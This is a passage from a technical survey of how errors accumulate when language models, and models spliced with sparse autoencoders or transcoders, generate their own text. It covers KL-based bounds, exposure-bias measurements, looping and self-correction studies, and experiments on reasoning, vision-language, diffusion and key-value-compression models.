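where *J* is the expected total reward. With a million candidates, 10,000 rollouts and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the loss is at most 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, whether answers have 10 tokens or 10,000.

The result depends on three conditions. One candidate must match the expert exactly, which learning theorists call realizability. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does; otherwise each added step multiplies the number of candidates, and ln *M* grows in proportion to *T*. Finally, *R* must not grow with sequence length.

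The reward condition resolves much of the apparent conflict with the quadratic bound, which allows a cost of up to 1 at every step, so that *R* = *T*. For a deterministic expert, the guaranteed loss grows with length as follows:

| Reward | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole rollout | No growth | Linear |
| Up to one point for every token | Linear | Quadratic |

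The other factor of *T* appears because the quadratic bound holds the error per token fixed. The new result instead fixes the number of training rollouts and bounds the error over each whole rollout, so the error per token must shrink as rollouts get longer. If two spliced models have the same error per token, the one that writes longer texts is still at greater risk.

A model that samples is a stochastic expert, which is slower to learn from than a deterministic one. The bound on a success rate still has no factor of *T*, but it shrinks as 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*. Foster and colleagues prove that when every token can earn a point, any learner may need a number of rollouts proportional to *T*², even if it can query the expert. If the effect of any single choice on the expected reward is limited, this number becomes proportional to *T*.

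Foster and colleagues used imitators with the same architecture as the expert, so an exact match was possible. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the reward lost hardly rose as the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps. But a small GPT-2-style transformer trained to close nested brackets failed more often on longer sequences. They attribute this to the task, which needs a more complex model as the sequences get longer. A measure of the size of the expert's weights also grew with length, which is only indirect evidence for this explanation.

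They also found that, in the walking task, imitators trained with squared error on the expert's actions could have nearly the same validation loss but very different rewards. Under log-loss, validation loss predicted reward well. Surrogates usually learn by squared error too, and although squared error on activations is a different objective, this result is a reason to compute KL even when the reconstruction error looks good.

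### What survives when no surrogate is exact

Sparse surrogates usually can't match the original model exactly, so realizability fails, or in statistical terms, the set of candidate surrogates is misspecified. The chain rule, the limits on success rates, and the step from Hellinger distance to lost reward still hold, because they apply to any two models, however they were trained.

With a sparse surrogate, more data is no longer guaranteed to bring the error towards zero. The version of the learning guarantee for misspecified candidates adds a term that is small only if some candidate is close to the expert in a very strict sense. Suppose the best candidate gives a deterministic expert's choice a probability of 99% at every token. After 100 tokens, the extra term is 2.01, which is more than the largest possible squared Hellinger distance.

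Log-loss can also favour the wrong candidate. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a construction, shown here for texts of 100 tokens. The original outputs "yes" 100 times on 99.9% of prompts and "no" 100 times on a rare type that makes up the other 0.1%. Surrogate A is perfect except on the rare prompts, where it gives each "no" a probability of 10%. Surrogate B is perfect on the rare prompts, but on a common type that makes up 23% of all prompts, it begins with "no" one time in five.

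| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a wrong text | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| KL per rollout | 0.23 nats | 0.05 nats |

Log-loss training would favor B, even though B fails 46 times as often as A. On a rare prompt, A's text is almost certain to go wrong within a few tokens. The rollout has then already failed, so further mistakes don't change the outcome, but each token up to the hundredth still adds 2.3 nats to the KL.

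In the worst case, the squared Hellinger distance of the model chosen by log-loss can exceed that of the best candidate by a factor of about *T* ln *W*, where *T* is the sequence length and *W* is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for a token and a candidate's. Rohatgi and colleagues show that mixing a little of the expert's probability into the candidate's inside the loss removes the dependence on *W*. Anyone training a surrogate could do this, since the original model supplies those probabilities. The factor of *T* remains, and they prove that no method based on separate losses for each token can avoid it in general, even with unlimited data. But their proof uses an extreme example, in which the best candidate's error is only 2 to the power −*T* and no parameters are shared between steps.

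Scores for whole sequences can avoid the factor. One that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse as a training objective compares the original with an equal mixture of the two models:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\left[\ln\frac{2P(w)}{P(w)+Q(w)}\right]$$

No rollout can contribute more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the score, however many tokens follow the first mistake. Surrogate A scores 0.0007 and surrogate B 0.024, which ranks them correctly. Training on this objective may be impractical, but evaluating a finished surrogate needs only the two models' probabilities for each sampled text. The score also limits the change in any success rate to √(2*S*). Pinsker's inequality on the ordinary KL gives a second limit, and since both are valid, the lower one applies. The score gives the lower limit for surrogate A (4 percentage points against 34), and the ordinary KL gives the lower limit for surrogate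 B (16 against 22).

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The version used so far, KL(*P*‖*Q*), is the forward KL, which averages over the original model's text. The reverse KL exchanges the two models:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim Q}\left[\sum_v Q(v \mid c_t)\,\ln\frac{Q(v \mid c_t)}{P(v \mid c_t)}\right]$$

This KL is measured on contexts from the spliced model's own rollouts, so it can't be computed from a fixed text. The spliced model has to generate text, which the original model then scores.

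Forward and reverse KL penalize different failures. Suppose that the spliced model falls into a repetitive loop in 1% of its rollouts, that the original would write such a loop with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and that the models otherwise agree. The forward KL is only 0.01 nats, because the spliced model moves just 1% of the probability away from the original's usual texts. The reverse KL is about 0.87 nats, because it averages over the spliced model's texts, including loops to which the original assigns almost no probability. A low forward KL is therefore compatible with rare but bizarre output. A low reverse KL is compatible with rare omissions. If the original adds a warning to 1% of its answers and the spliced model does so with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, the reverse KL is only 0.01 nats, while the forward KL is about 0.87.

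TV is the same in both directions, so the Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber inequalities hold with either the forward or the reverse KL. In the loop example, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any success rate to 7 percentage points using the forward KL and 66 using the reverse. The true maximum is 1 percentage point.

A third quantity is easy to confuse with these. The generation loss used to compare spliced models with imitation learners averages *D*, the forward per-token KL, over the spliced model's own contexts. The sum is not the KL divergence between whole sequences in either direction, so the inequalities don't apply to it directly. It still gives a limit, though a weaker one. Sun and colleagues show for diffusion models that TV over whole outputs is at most the sum of the TVs at each step, averaged over the student's own states. Their proof uses the same step-by-step replacement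 as the recoverability bound, and it works equally well for models that write one token after another. Applying Pinsker's inequality at each step then gives

$$\mathrm{TV} \le T\sqrt{\bar{D}/2}$$

where the bar marks the average per token. This limit grows in proportion to *T*, while the one from the chain rule grows as √*T*. At 0.02 nats per token it reaches 1 after only 10 tokens, where the chain rule gives 0.32. To get the slower growth from the spliced model's own rollouts, a researcher has to compute the reverse KL at each position.

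## Whether language models drift on their own output

Theory gives an upper bound on the error that can accumulate during generation, but the actual amount has to be measured. Most measurements come from ordinary language models with no surrogate. The measurements test whether a model predicts worse after its own text than after text from its reference, which is usually human writing or another model.

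### Where the claim came from

The idea that teacher forcing causes drift became prominent in text generation in 2015. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) argued that early mistakes can grow quickly because they may put the model in a state it never reached in training. They replaced some of the true tokens in the training contexts with the model's own predictions. On image captions, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6.

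In a control experiment in the same paper, the replacement tokens were random words rather than the model's predictions, and the score still rose to 29.2. Part of the gain therefore came without any training on the model's own mistakes. For a second task, predicting the grammatical structure of sentences, Bengio and colleagues said it was unclear whether the method had reduced overfitting or the mismatch between training and use.

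Ranzato and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the mismatch "exposure bias" and wrote that errors would quickly accumulate. They worked on translation, summaries and captions, with outputs typically 10 to 30 words long. Their method trained on the model's own output and also rewarded high scores on the evaluation metric, so a better score could have come from either change. Both papers compared final scores and did not measure whether errors became more frequent as generation went on.

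### Is teacher forcing at fault?

Schmidt objected in 2019 that maximum-likelihood training has to use true contexts, because it maximises the probability of whole texts, and that probability is the product of each token's probability given the true tokens before it. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution exactly this way. If it then writes badly, it has failed to generalise from the training texts to other texts.

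Likelihood on a test set measures only some of this failure. Suppose one model gives 1% of its probability to a sensible new sentence, and another gives the same 1% to gibberish. If neither sentence is in the test set, the two models can have identical test scores. Schmidt therefore defines exposure bias as a lack of generalisation by some measure other than likelihood. Researchers usually leave that measure unstated. On this view, proposed remedies work mainly as regularisation, by discouraging overfitting. The gain from random words in the captioning experiment fits this account.

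The argument addresses the cause of drift but not its size. It also supports teacher forcing only for models trained on likelihood. A surrogate trained to minimise squared error on activations has no such guarantee, even with unlimited data.

### Swapping the prefix

He et al. (2019) tested for exposure bias by varying whether a human or the model wrote the beginning of a text. If a model's own prefixes harm its later output, human prefixes should improve it, and the improvement should grow with the length of the prefix.

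Their first measure, EB-M, follows these steps:

1. Take the first 20 tokens of a Wikipedia passage as a prompt.
2. Extend the prompt with a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens, either from the human text or sampled from the model.
3. Let the model write 20 more tokens.
4. Score these 20 tokens for quality or diversity, and divide the average score after human prefixes by the average after model prefixes.

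A ratio of 1 means the model's own prefixes did no harm. With a 16-layer transformer, the BLEU ratios were between 0.998 and 1.003 and did not rise with prefix length. The ratio for one diversity score rose slightly, from 1.002 to 1.008. Shuffling the words of the human prefix had a much larger effect, with ratios from 1.06 at 20 tokens to 1.10 at 60.

EB-M can miss a continuation that reads well but has nothing to do with its prefix, because it scores the continuation separately. The second measure, EB-C, compares next-token distributions instead:

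$$\text{EB-C}(l) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{model}}\big[d(c)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{reference}}\big[d(c)\big]}$$

Here *c* is a context with a prefix of length *l*, and *d*(*c*) is a distance between the model's and the reference's next-token distributions. Suppose the reference starts with A half the time and with B otherwise, while the model starts with A 90% of the time. If *d* for the second token is 0.4 after A and 0 after B, it averages 0.20 on the reference's prefixes and 0.36 on the model's own, so EB-C is 0.36/0.20 = 1.8.

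For this measure, He and colleagues used one transformer as the reference and trained a smaller one on its samples. EB-C was at most 1.03, with no upward trend, while shuffled prefixes gave about 1.9. The smaller model also recovered from shuffled prefixes, as the shuffling mattered less the more tokens it wrote before being scored. Human raters judged continuations by the larger model and scored them about 1% lower for quality and 3% to 4% lower for consistency after model-written prefixes. These gaps did not clearly grow either.

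The ratios are low partly because the smaller model was a poor copy. Its perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on Wikipedia text was 84, against 24 for the reference, which is a difference in loss of 1.25 nats per token. If drift added 0.05 nats to an error of 1.25, the ratio would be only 1.04. The same drift in a spliced model with an error of 0.05 nats would give a ratio of 2. A ratio near 1 therefore means that drift is small compared with the model's other errors, which may be large.

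### Excess accumulated error

Arora and colleagues instead added up errors along the whole rollout, using the correspondence with behaviour cloning. Excess accumulated error is the percentage by which the generation loss defined earlier exceeds the fixed-text loss, with every context in the latter taken from the reference:

$$\text{ExAccErr}(l) = 100\% \times \frac{L_{\text{gen}}(l) - L_{\text{fixed}}(l)}{L_{\text{fixed}}(l)}$$

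If a model accumulates 5 nats of error over 100 tokens in the reference's contexts and 7 nats in its own, the excess is 40%. The excess would be zero if the model's own text did not make its predictions worse.

Arora and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and let it continue up to 512 tokens. Total error grew almost quadratically with length. The size of the excess depended heavily on how the program chose tokens:

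| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Top-p sampling (*p* = 0.94) | 49% | 0.22 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling (100 most probable tokens) | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

The curve is "almost quadratic" in shape, but the amounts are modest. An excess of 61% means the total is 1.6 times what would be expected without accumulation. With a loss of at most 1 per step, the worst-case bound would allow a total hundreds of times as large.

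Perplexity cannot reveal this excess. Across text lengths, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error in the reference's contexts, but only 0.40 with the average error in the model's own rollouts. The first correlation is high almost by definition, since the two quantities differ only by the loss of the reference itself. The table gives a stronger reason to distrust perplexity here, because every row has the same model and hence the same perplexity, yet the excess ranges from 25% to 70%.

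### Why the two studies disagree

| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Human text, or a transformer whose samples trained the tested model | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia |
| Tested model | Transformers trained for the study | Smallest GPT-2, which did not learn from the reference |
| Decoding | Mainly plain sampling | Greedy, beam search and sampling |
| Length | Prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, with some checks at 80 and 100 | Up to 512 tokens |
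| Measure | Text scores, human ratings, and distances at one position | KL summed over the rollout |

Length explains much of the disagreement. If the excess under plain sampling grew linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be about 5% after 60 tokens, and the error at the 60th token alone would be about 9% above the baseline. He and colleagues found at most 3%, so a difference remains, but a reader of short passages would not notice an excess of either size.

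The choice of distance may explain some of the rest. He and colleagues used total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which are bounded. KL divergence is unbounded, so a few contexts where the model gives almost no probability to the reference's likely tokens can dominate the sum.

The reference is the weakest part of the GPT-2 experiment. The tested model never learned from this fine-tuned model, so their differences include everything that fine-tuning changed. One greedy rollout repeated a sentence about a blockade being broken on 23 December. Such text was probably rare in both models' training data, so their disagreement on it is hard to interpret as a failure to imitate. Greedy decoding also produces unusual text even from a good copy of the reference, so the greedy excess reflects both imitation errors and the decoding rule. The 39% figure for sampling at temperature 1 is less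 affected by the decoding rule.

In recent work on distillation, a small student model learns from a larger teacher, which is a more natural reference than the fine-tuned GPT-2. *DistillLens* (2026) defines excess accumulated error relative to that teacher. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter student's next-token distributions on its own text and on text by its teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and concludes that the student has exposure bias. It also reports a "reversed exposure bias" when the teacher supervises text that the student wrote. So although the teacher's predictions are the right standard for judging imitation, they may not be good guidance in every context a student can reach.

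### Longer rollouts from larger models

Drift also appears in a test that needs no second model. A model's surprise at a token is minus the log-probability it assigns to that token. Its entropy is its average surprise at tokens it samples itself, and its log loss is its average surprise at the tokens of human text. If the model matched human writing, the two would be equal at every position. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found instead that the entropy of GPT-2 and an older recurrent model rose as they generated text.

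In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) repeated the test on four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters, using samples of up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly with position, while entropy in the models' own text kept rising. The drift would therefore not have shown up in a plot of loss against position in a human document.

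On Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap between entropy and log loss barely shrank as models grew, falling roughly as model size to the power −0.05. Even at a power of −0.10, reducing the gap by 90% would take a model ten billion times larger. For computer code the power was about −0.3, so the same reduction would take a model about 2,000 times larger.

Cao and colleagues offer a simple explanation. A model has to give some probability to a great many rare tokens, and sampling one of them creates an unfamiliar context. If the *r*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*r*^α, the chance of drawing a token that appeared only once among *m* training tokens falls as

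$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

In prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps. In the code dataset, α was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. The observed exponents are close to these predictions, though three datasets are few for testing such a law.

Chatbot users rarely notice this kind of drift because developers suppress it with truncated sampling, which removes improbable tokens, and instruction tuning, which lowers entropy. Both methods raise the log loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy was too low.

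At low temperature, language models usually fail by repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on competition mathematics problems. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A perfect copy would have looped as rarely as the teacher, so the student's own errors must account for most of the difference.

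For one problem, Pipis and colleagues cut the student's response just before its final loop and had the teacher continue from there with greedy decoding. The teacher made substantial progress without looping, so the student had failed in a context from which its teacher could recover. This is a single case, but it matches the distinction between a mistake that an expert can repair and one that the learner can repair.

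Two mechanisms could turn small errors into loops. In the first, the useful next step is hard to identify but repeating something is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the useful step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. A student that can't tell the useful step from four alternatives spreads the 0.7 over all five, giving each 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement, which still has probability 0.3, and may do so again each time the situation recurs. In the second mechanism, several steps are about equally good, and a small error makes the student favour one of them. Similar contexts produce similar errors, so the student keeps making the same choice. Repetition then reinforces itself, because a model assigns higher probability to further repetition when the text already repeats.

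Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the students' responses were still much longer than the teacher's, so randomness had hidden the underlying errors without correcting them.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

Accuracy can fall with length for reasons other than compounding. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives three possible causes of factual errors in long answers. Early errors may spread, a long context may be harder to use, or the model may have already used the facts it can reproduce reliably. An experiment has to separate these causes before its results can count as evidence for drift.

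Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the first two by editing the history. The models had to keep a running sum, using a dictionary in the prompt that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have been correct after 15 turns.

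Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous sum correctly, even if that sum was wrong. With an error-free history, any loss of accuracy must come from the length of the context. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no such loss, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

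One possible cause is that the contexts are unfamiliar. Another is that the models continue the pattern of the preceding text, which is what next-token training rewards. A text with many wrong sums is likely to contain more, and a better predictor may follow that pattern more closely, which would explain why scale did not help. Removing old turns from the context helped, but this works only when the task does not depend on those turns.

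Tasks with artificial histories can exaggerate or understate what happens in practice. Sinha and colleagues also read recorded failures of AI agents and judged that about 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Such judgements are subjective, and an agent that repeats a mistake may lack the ability to do better.

#### Correcting an error in one's own answer

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they do not use it. The test puts the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. The "blind spot" is

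$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when a mistake is in its own response rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's and 20% when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, which means that the models were often able to correct their own mistakes but didn't do so without the added word.

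Most of the errors in this test were inserted, so 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models miss errors in ordinary use. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Tsui also found part of the mechanism in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. At the last token of an error, the residual stream differs depending on whether the error is the user's or the model's. Averaging this difference gives a single direction. Subtracting that direction at layer 13 while the model processed an error in its own response made it correct errors more often, and subtracting random directions of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so at least one other mechanism can start a correction.

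### How reasoning models change the result

Models trained to reason recover much better from wrong statements. In the running-sum task, Qwen3 models with thinking enabled kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at a task, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each new turn mostly from scratch. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate the effect of earlier errors.

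Tsui's results also point to training data. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. After an error in its own response, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time with thinking off, 87% with thinking off and "Wait" added, and 84% with thinking on. Fine-tuning an ordinary Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models still drift, as the looping experiments show. Their training includes many examples of checking and starting again, which are easy steps to repeat. In another example from Pipis and colleagues, the student reached a contradiction, restarted, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times. To recover, a model has to notice its error and then make a different attempt. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover more often.

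### What carries over to a spliced model

The student-teacher setting is the closest match to splicing, because in both cases one model imitates another and makes systematic errors. Excess accumulated error therefore applies directly to a spliced model, with the original model as the reference. It should also depend on the decoding method, as it does for students, so a low excess when sampling at temperature 1 is weak evidence about greedy rollouts.

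The reassuring results of He and colleagues apply less well to surrogates. They argue that a model trained on likelihood should predict best in the contexts it writes most often, because both follow from what was common in its training data. A surrogate can break this link, because it may make the spliced model write more of a kind of text whose activations the surrogate has not learned to reconstruct. The models that recovered from a shuffled prefix were also complete models, whose layers had all been trained together.

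A spliced model keeps the original's attention heads and all the layers that no surrogate replaces, but its ability to recover from errors depends on what information the surrogate passes on. If the lower layers detect a contradiction and a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream drops that signal, the upper layers cannot act on it. A single transcoder poses less of this risk because it leaves everything that earlier layers wrote to the stream in place.

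A splice could lose information such as the direction that Tsui found. This loss could help or hurt correction, and it might help by weakening the signal that an error is the model's own. But the other mechanisms of recovery may also depend on features that are rarely active in ordinary text. Tsui found that the median example in five common instruction datasets contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two datasets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. A surrogate trained on text with few corrections has few examples from which to learn to reconstruct the activations involved. If it reconstructs them poorly, its average score on similar text would barely change. The Qwen3 autoencoders trained on educational web pages may have this weakness, although the original models can correct themselves well with thinking enabled.

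Surrogates may also be prone to the second looping mechanism. A surrogate's output is a fixed function of its input, so similar activations will usually produce similar errors. If an error tips a near tie towards restating a fact, it will tend to do so again when the same situation recurs. Averaging KL over unrelated passages counts these as separate small errors and doesn't show that they would all push a rollout in the same direction.

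Self-conditioning has a different consequence because it affects the original model too. Suppose the spliced model makes three arithmetic mistakes, then a fourth that the original would also make given the same text. Per-token KL is low at the fourth mistake, even though the splice caused the first three and the answer is wrong. A spliced model can therefore match the original closely in every context it reaches and still solve fewer problems.

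## What happened when altered models were left to generate

Few researchers have let a spliced model write more than a short answer. For text, there appear to be little more than three published experiments. One is the formal-language study mentioned earlier, whose models wrote strings from artificial grammars. The other two tested a reasoning model that wrote thousands of tokens and a model that answers questions about images. None of them compared per-token KL on the spliced model's own text with per-token KL on given text, so there is still no direct measurement of excess accumulated error for a surrogate. Image generators and language models altered to save memory provide less direct evidence.

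### Sparse adapters in a reasoning model

The longest rollouts come from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. Their original model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning transcripts. At all 28 layers, they replaced its MLP with the MLP from before fine-tuning plus a transcoder trained to supply the difference:

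$$\text{MLP}_{\text{before}}(x) + \text{TC}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{after}}(x)$$

These transcoders are called adapters. The attention layers were unchanged from the reasoning model, and no error terms corrected the output. An adapter averaged between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, depending on the training settings.

On text sampled from the original model, the densest adapters gave a different top token at 9.2% of positions, or about 370 times in a 4,000-token solution. The spliced models still wrote coherent solutions when sampled at temperature 0.7. These solutions matched the original model's in length, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25, a harder mathematics competition. The spliced models typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added.

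Some rollouts broke down. Hu and colleagues called a response degenerate if repeats of a single phrase of up to five tokens filled more than a quarter of any 200-token window.

| Model | Different top token on the original's text | Degenerate responses, four benchmarks | Degenerate responses, AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary MLPs, fine-tuned to match the original | 8.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
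| Adapters, about 10 active features | 9.2% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Adapters, about 0.1 active features | 13.6% | 12.0% | 26.7% |
| MLPs from before fine-tuning, no adapters | 28.5% | 31.6% | 44.3% |

The fixed-text score ranks these models correctly but is a poor measure of how much they differ. The densest adapters scored within a percentage point of the fine-tuned MLPs on fixed text but degenerated almost three times as often. Accuracy would not have revealed this either, since it varied much less between adapters than the degeneration rate did. Hu and colleagues suggest that the loops occur mainly on problems the models would have got wrong anyway.

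Ordinary transcoders would face a harder test, because here the old MLPs still did most of the computation and only the difference passed through sparse features. Hu and colleagues also trained all the adapters together, partly on the KL divergence of the final output, so the upper adapters learned from inputs that the lower ones had already altered. The training transcripts averaged about 7,500 tokens, so training covered late positions too. Another model, QwQ-32B, had written these transcripts, so the adapters never trained on their own mistakes. The experiment shows that a language model can write long text with a sparse component in every layer and no error terms, but it can't show that transcoders replacing whole MLPs would do the same.

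Because the spliced model could generate text, Hu and colleagues could test explanations over entire rollouts. They traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often use when they begin to recheck their work, to 5,623 of the 229,000 adapter features. Removing these features cut the word's frequency from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and shortened the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. This finding carried over to the original model, where suppressing the same features also shortened responses, with a slight loss of accuracy.

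### A vision-language model that stopped making sense

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used captioned images to train SAEs on LLaVA-Next 7B, a language model that also takes images as input. Each SAE reconstructed the residual stream at one of five layers between 8 and 24, with about five active features per token.

They then spliced in one SAE at a time and tested the model on three benchmarks of questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when the SAE was applied only to image tokens, but when it was applied to every token, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model's responses were incoherent. On held-out captions, the same SAEs had recovered about as much loss, relative to zero ablation, as SAEs for text-only models usually do.

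Self-generated context is an unlikely cause of the wrong answers. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, and when the model picks its first token, the context contains only the image and the question. Rajaram and colleagues attribute the errors to a shift in the type of text, since their SAEs were trained on captions with simple instructions and the benchmarks used complex multiple-choice questions. That would be corpus shift, which would affect the model before it had generated any text.

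Exposure bias may still have made the responses less coherent. Measuring the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the question would help to separate the two causes. If these probabilities already favour the right letter no more often than chance, the model's own text did not contribute to the loss of accuracy. Splicing in the SAE only on the generated tokens, and leaving the question intact, would show how much harm the SAE does after the prompt.

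The good result for image tokens is only weak evidence that the SAEs reconstruct them well. In a separate experiment, Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at various layers and found that doing this after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. By then, the image information had apparently moved to the text tokens. Three of the five SAEs were at layers 16, 20 and 24, where even a bad reconstruction of the image tokens might do little harm.

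### Image generators

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes part of it at each step, using the previous step's output as input. This is the same kind of feedback loop as in free-running generation, except that the model feeds back a large array of continuous values, called a latent, instead of tokens.

*DifFRACT* tested transcoders in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that works in four steps. Its first 16 blocks each have one MLP for image data and one for text. The test replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at every step, without error terms, and left the remaining 41 blocks unchanged. Over 512 prompts, the final latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.784 to those of the original model. The images kept the original composition, object placement and style, but differed in textures and other fine details.

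It is hard to say how much of this difference built up from step to step, because each transcoder's error also spreads through later blocks within a single step, as it does between the layers of a language model. The equivalent of fixed-text evaluation would be to give the spliced model the original model's latent at the start of every step and measure the error of that step alone. The gap between that error and the error in free-running generation would show how much was added by feeding the spliced model its own latents.

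A second measurement in *DifFRACT* isolates the loop better. It used the local replacement model, whose error terms leave only rounding differences from the original model. The replacement ran at one of the four steps, and the original model ran at the other three. The mean squared error of the final latent was 0.000079 when the replacement ran at the last step and 0.025, about 300 times as large, when it ran at the first. If the rounding errors were of similar size at each step, each later step of the original model multiplied the squared error by six to eight.

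Here errors compound in an unaltered model, which fits the theory of continuous actions better than the theory of discrete actions. The image result is a poor guide to how fast errors grow in text, because choosing a token usually erases a rounding difference.

For comparison, *One-Step is Enough* (2024) inserted SAEs into SDXL Turbo, which can produce an image in a single step and so has no loop. On 100 prompts, replacing one block's contribution with its SAE reconstruction changed the images only slightly. The difference from the *DifFRACT* result can't be attributed to the loop alone, because *DifFRACT* replaced 32 MLPs rather than a single block's contribution.

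### Compressed keys and values

The closest analogue to a surrogate with both fixed-text and generation scores comes from work on reducing memory use. When a language model generates text, its attention heads store a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In *Looped Latent Attention*, O'Neill and Reid (2026) trained a codec that compresses these vectors in a frozen model and reconstructs them for attention. Like an SAE, the codec replaces true activations with approximations that contain systematic errors, but its code is neither sparse nor meant for interpretation.

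Their main test model, Ouro-1.4B, passes each token through the same 24 layers four times, so each head stores four keys and four values per token and layer. The codec joins the four keys into one vector *x* of 512 numbers, subtracts the mean μ and keeps a short code *c*. A separate matrix then rebuilds the key for each pass *t*:

$$c = (x-\mu)\,W_{\text{down}}, \qquad \hat{x}_t = c\,W_{\text{up},t}^{\top} + \mu_t$$

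A separate codec compresses the four values. At 4× compression, 96 numbers represent the keys and 160 represent the values, replacing 1,024 numbers in total. Training on text supplied to the model minimised the KL divergence from the original model plus the error in each attention output.

O'Neill and Reid compared this codec with other ways of saving the same amount of memory. They measured KL on held-out text and accuracy on GSM8K, where the model writes a solution of up to 256 tokens. For MMLU, they compared the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model generated no text.

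| Method at 4× compression | KL (nats per token) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0 | 79.4% | 68.2% |
| Codec across the four passes | 0.059 | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| Codec across attention heads | 0.122 | 52.2% | 65.7% |
| Keys and values shared between layers | 0.267 | 66.0% | 66.6% |
| Numbers stored at lower precision | Not reported | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| Last pass reused for all four | Not reported | 0.0% | 53.7% |

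The method with the lowest KL also did best in generation, but the other two trained methods did not follow this pattern. Compression across heads had less than half the KL of sharing between layers, yet its solve rate was 14 percentage points lower. MMLU scores barely differ across the first five rows of the table. Reusing the last pass left the MMLU score well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the model solved no GSM8K problems.

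Comparing codecs with almost the same KL makes the point more strongly:

| Codec | Compression | KL (nats per token) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across heads | 4× | 0.122 | 52.2% |
| Across heads | 5.33× | 0.123 | 18.0% |
| Across heads | 21.33× | 0.128 | 68.0% |
| Across the four passes | 21.33× | 0.128 | 74.0% |

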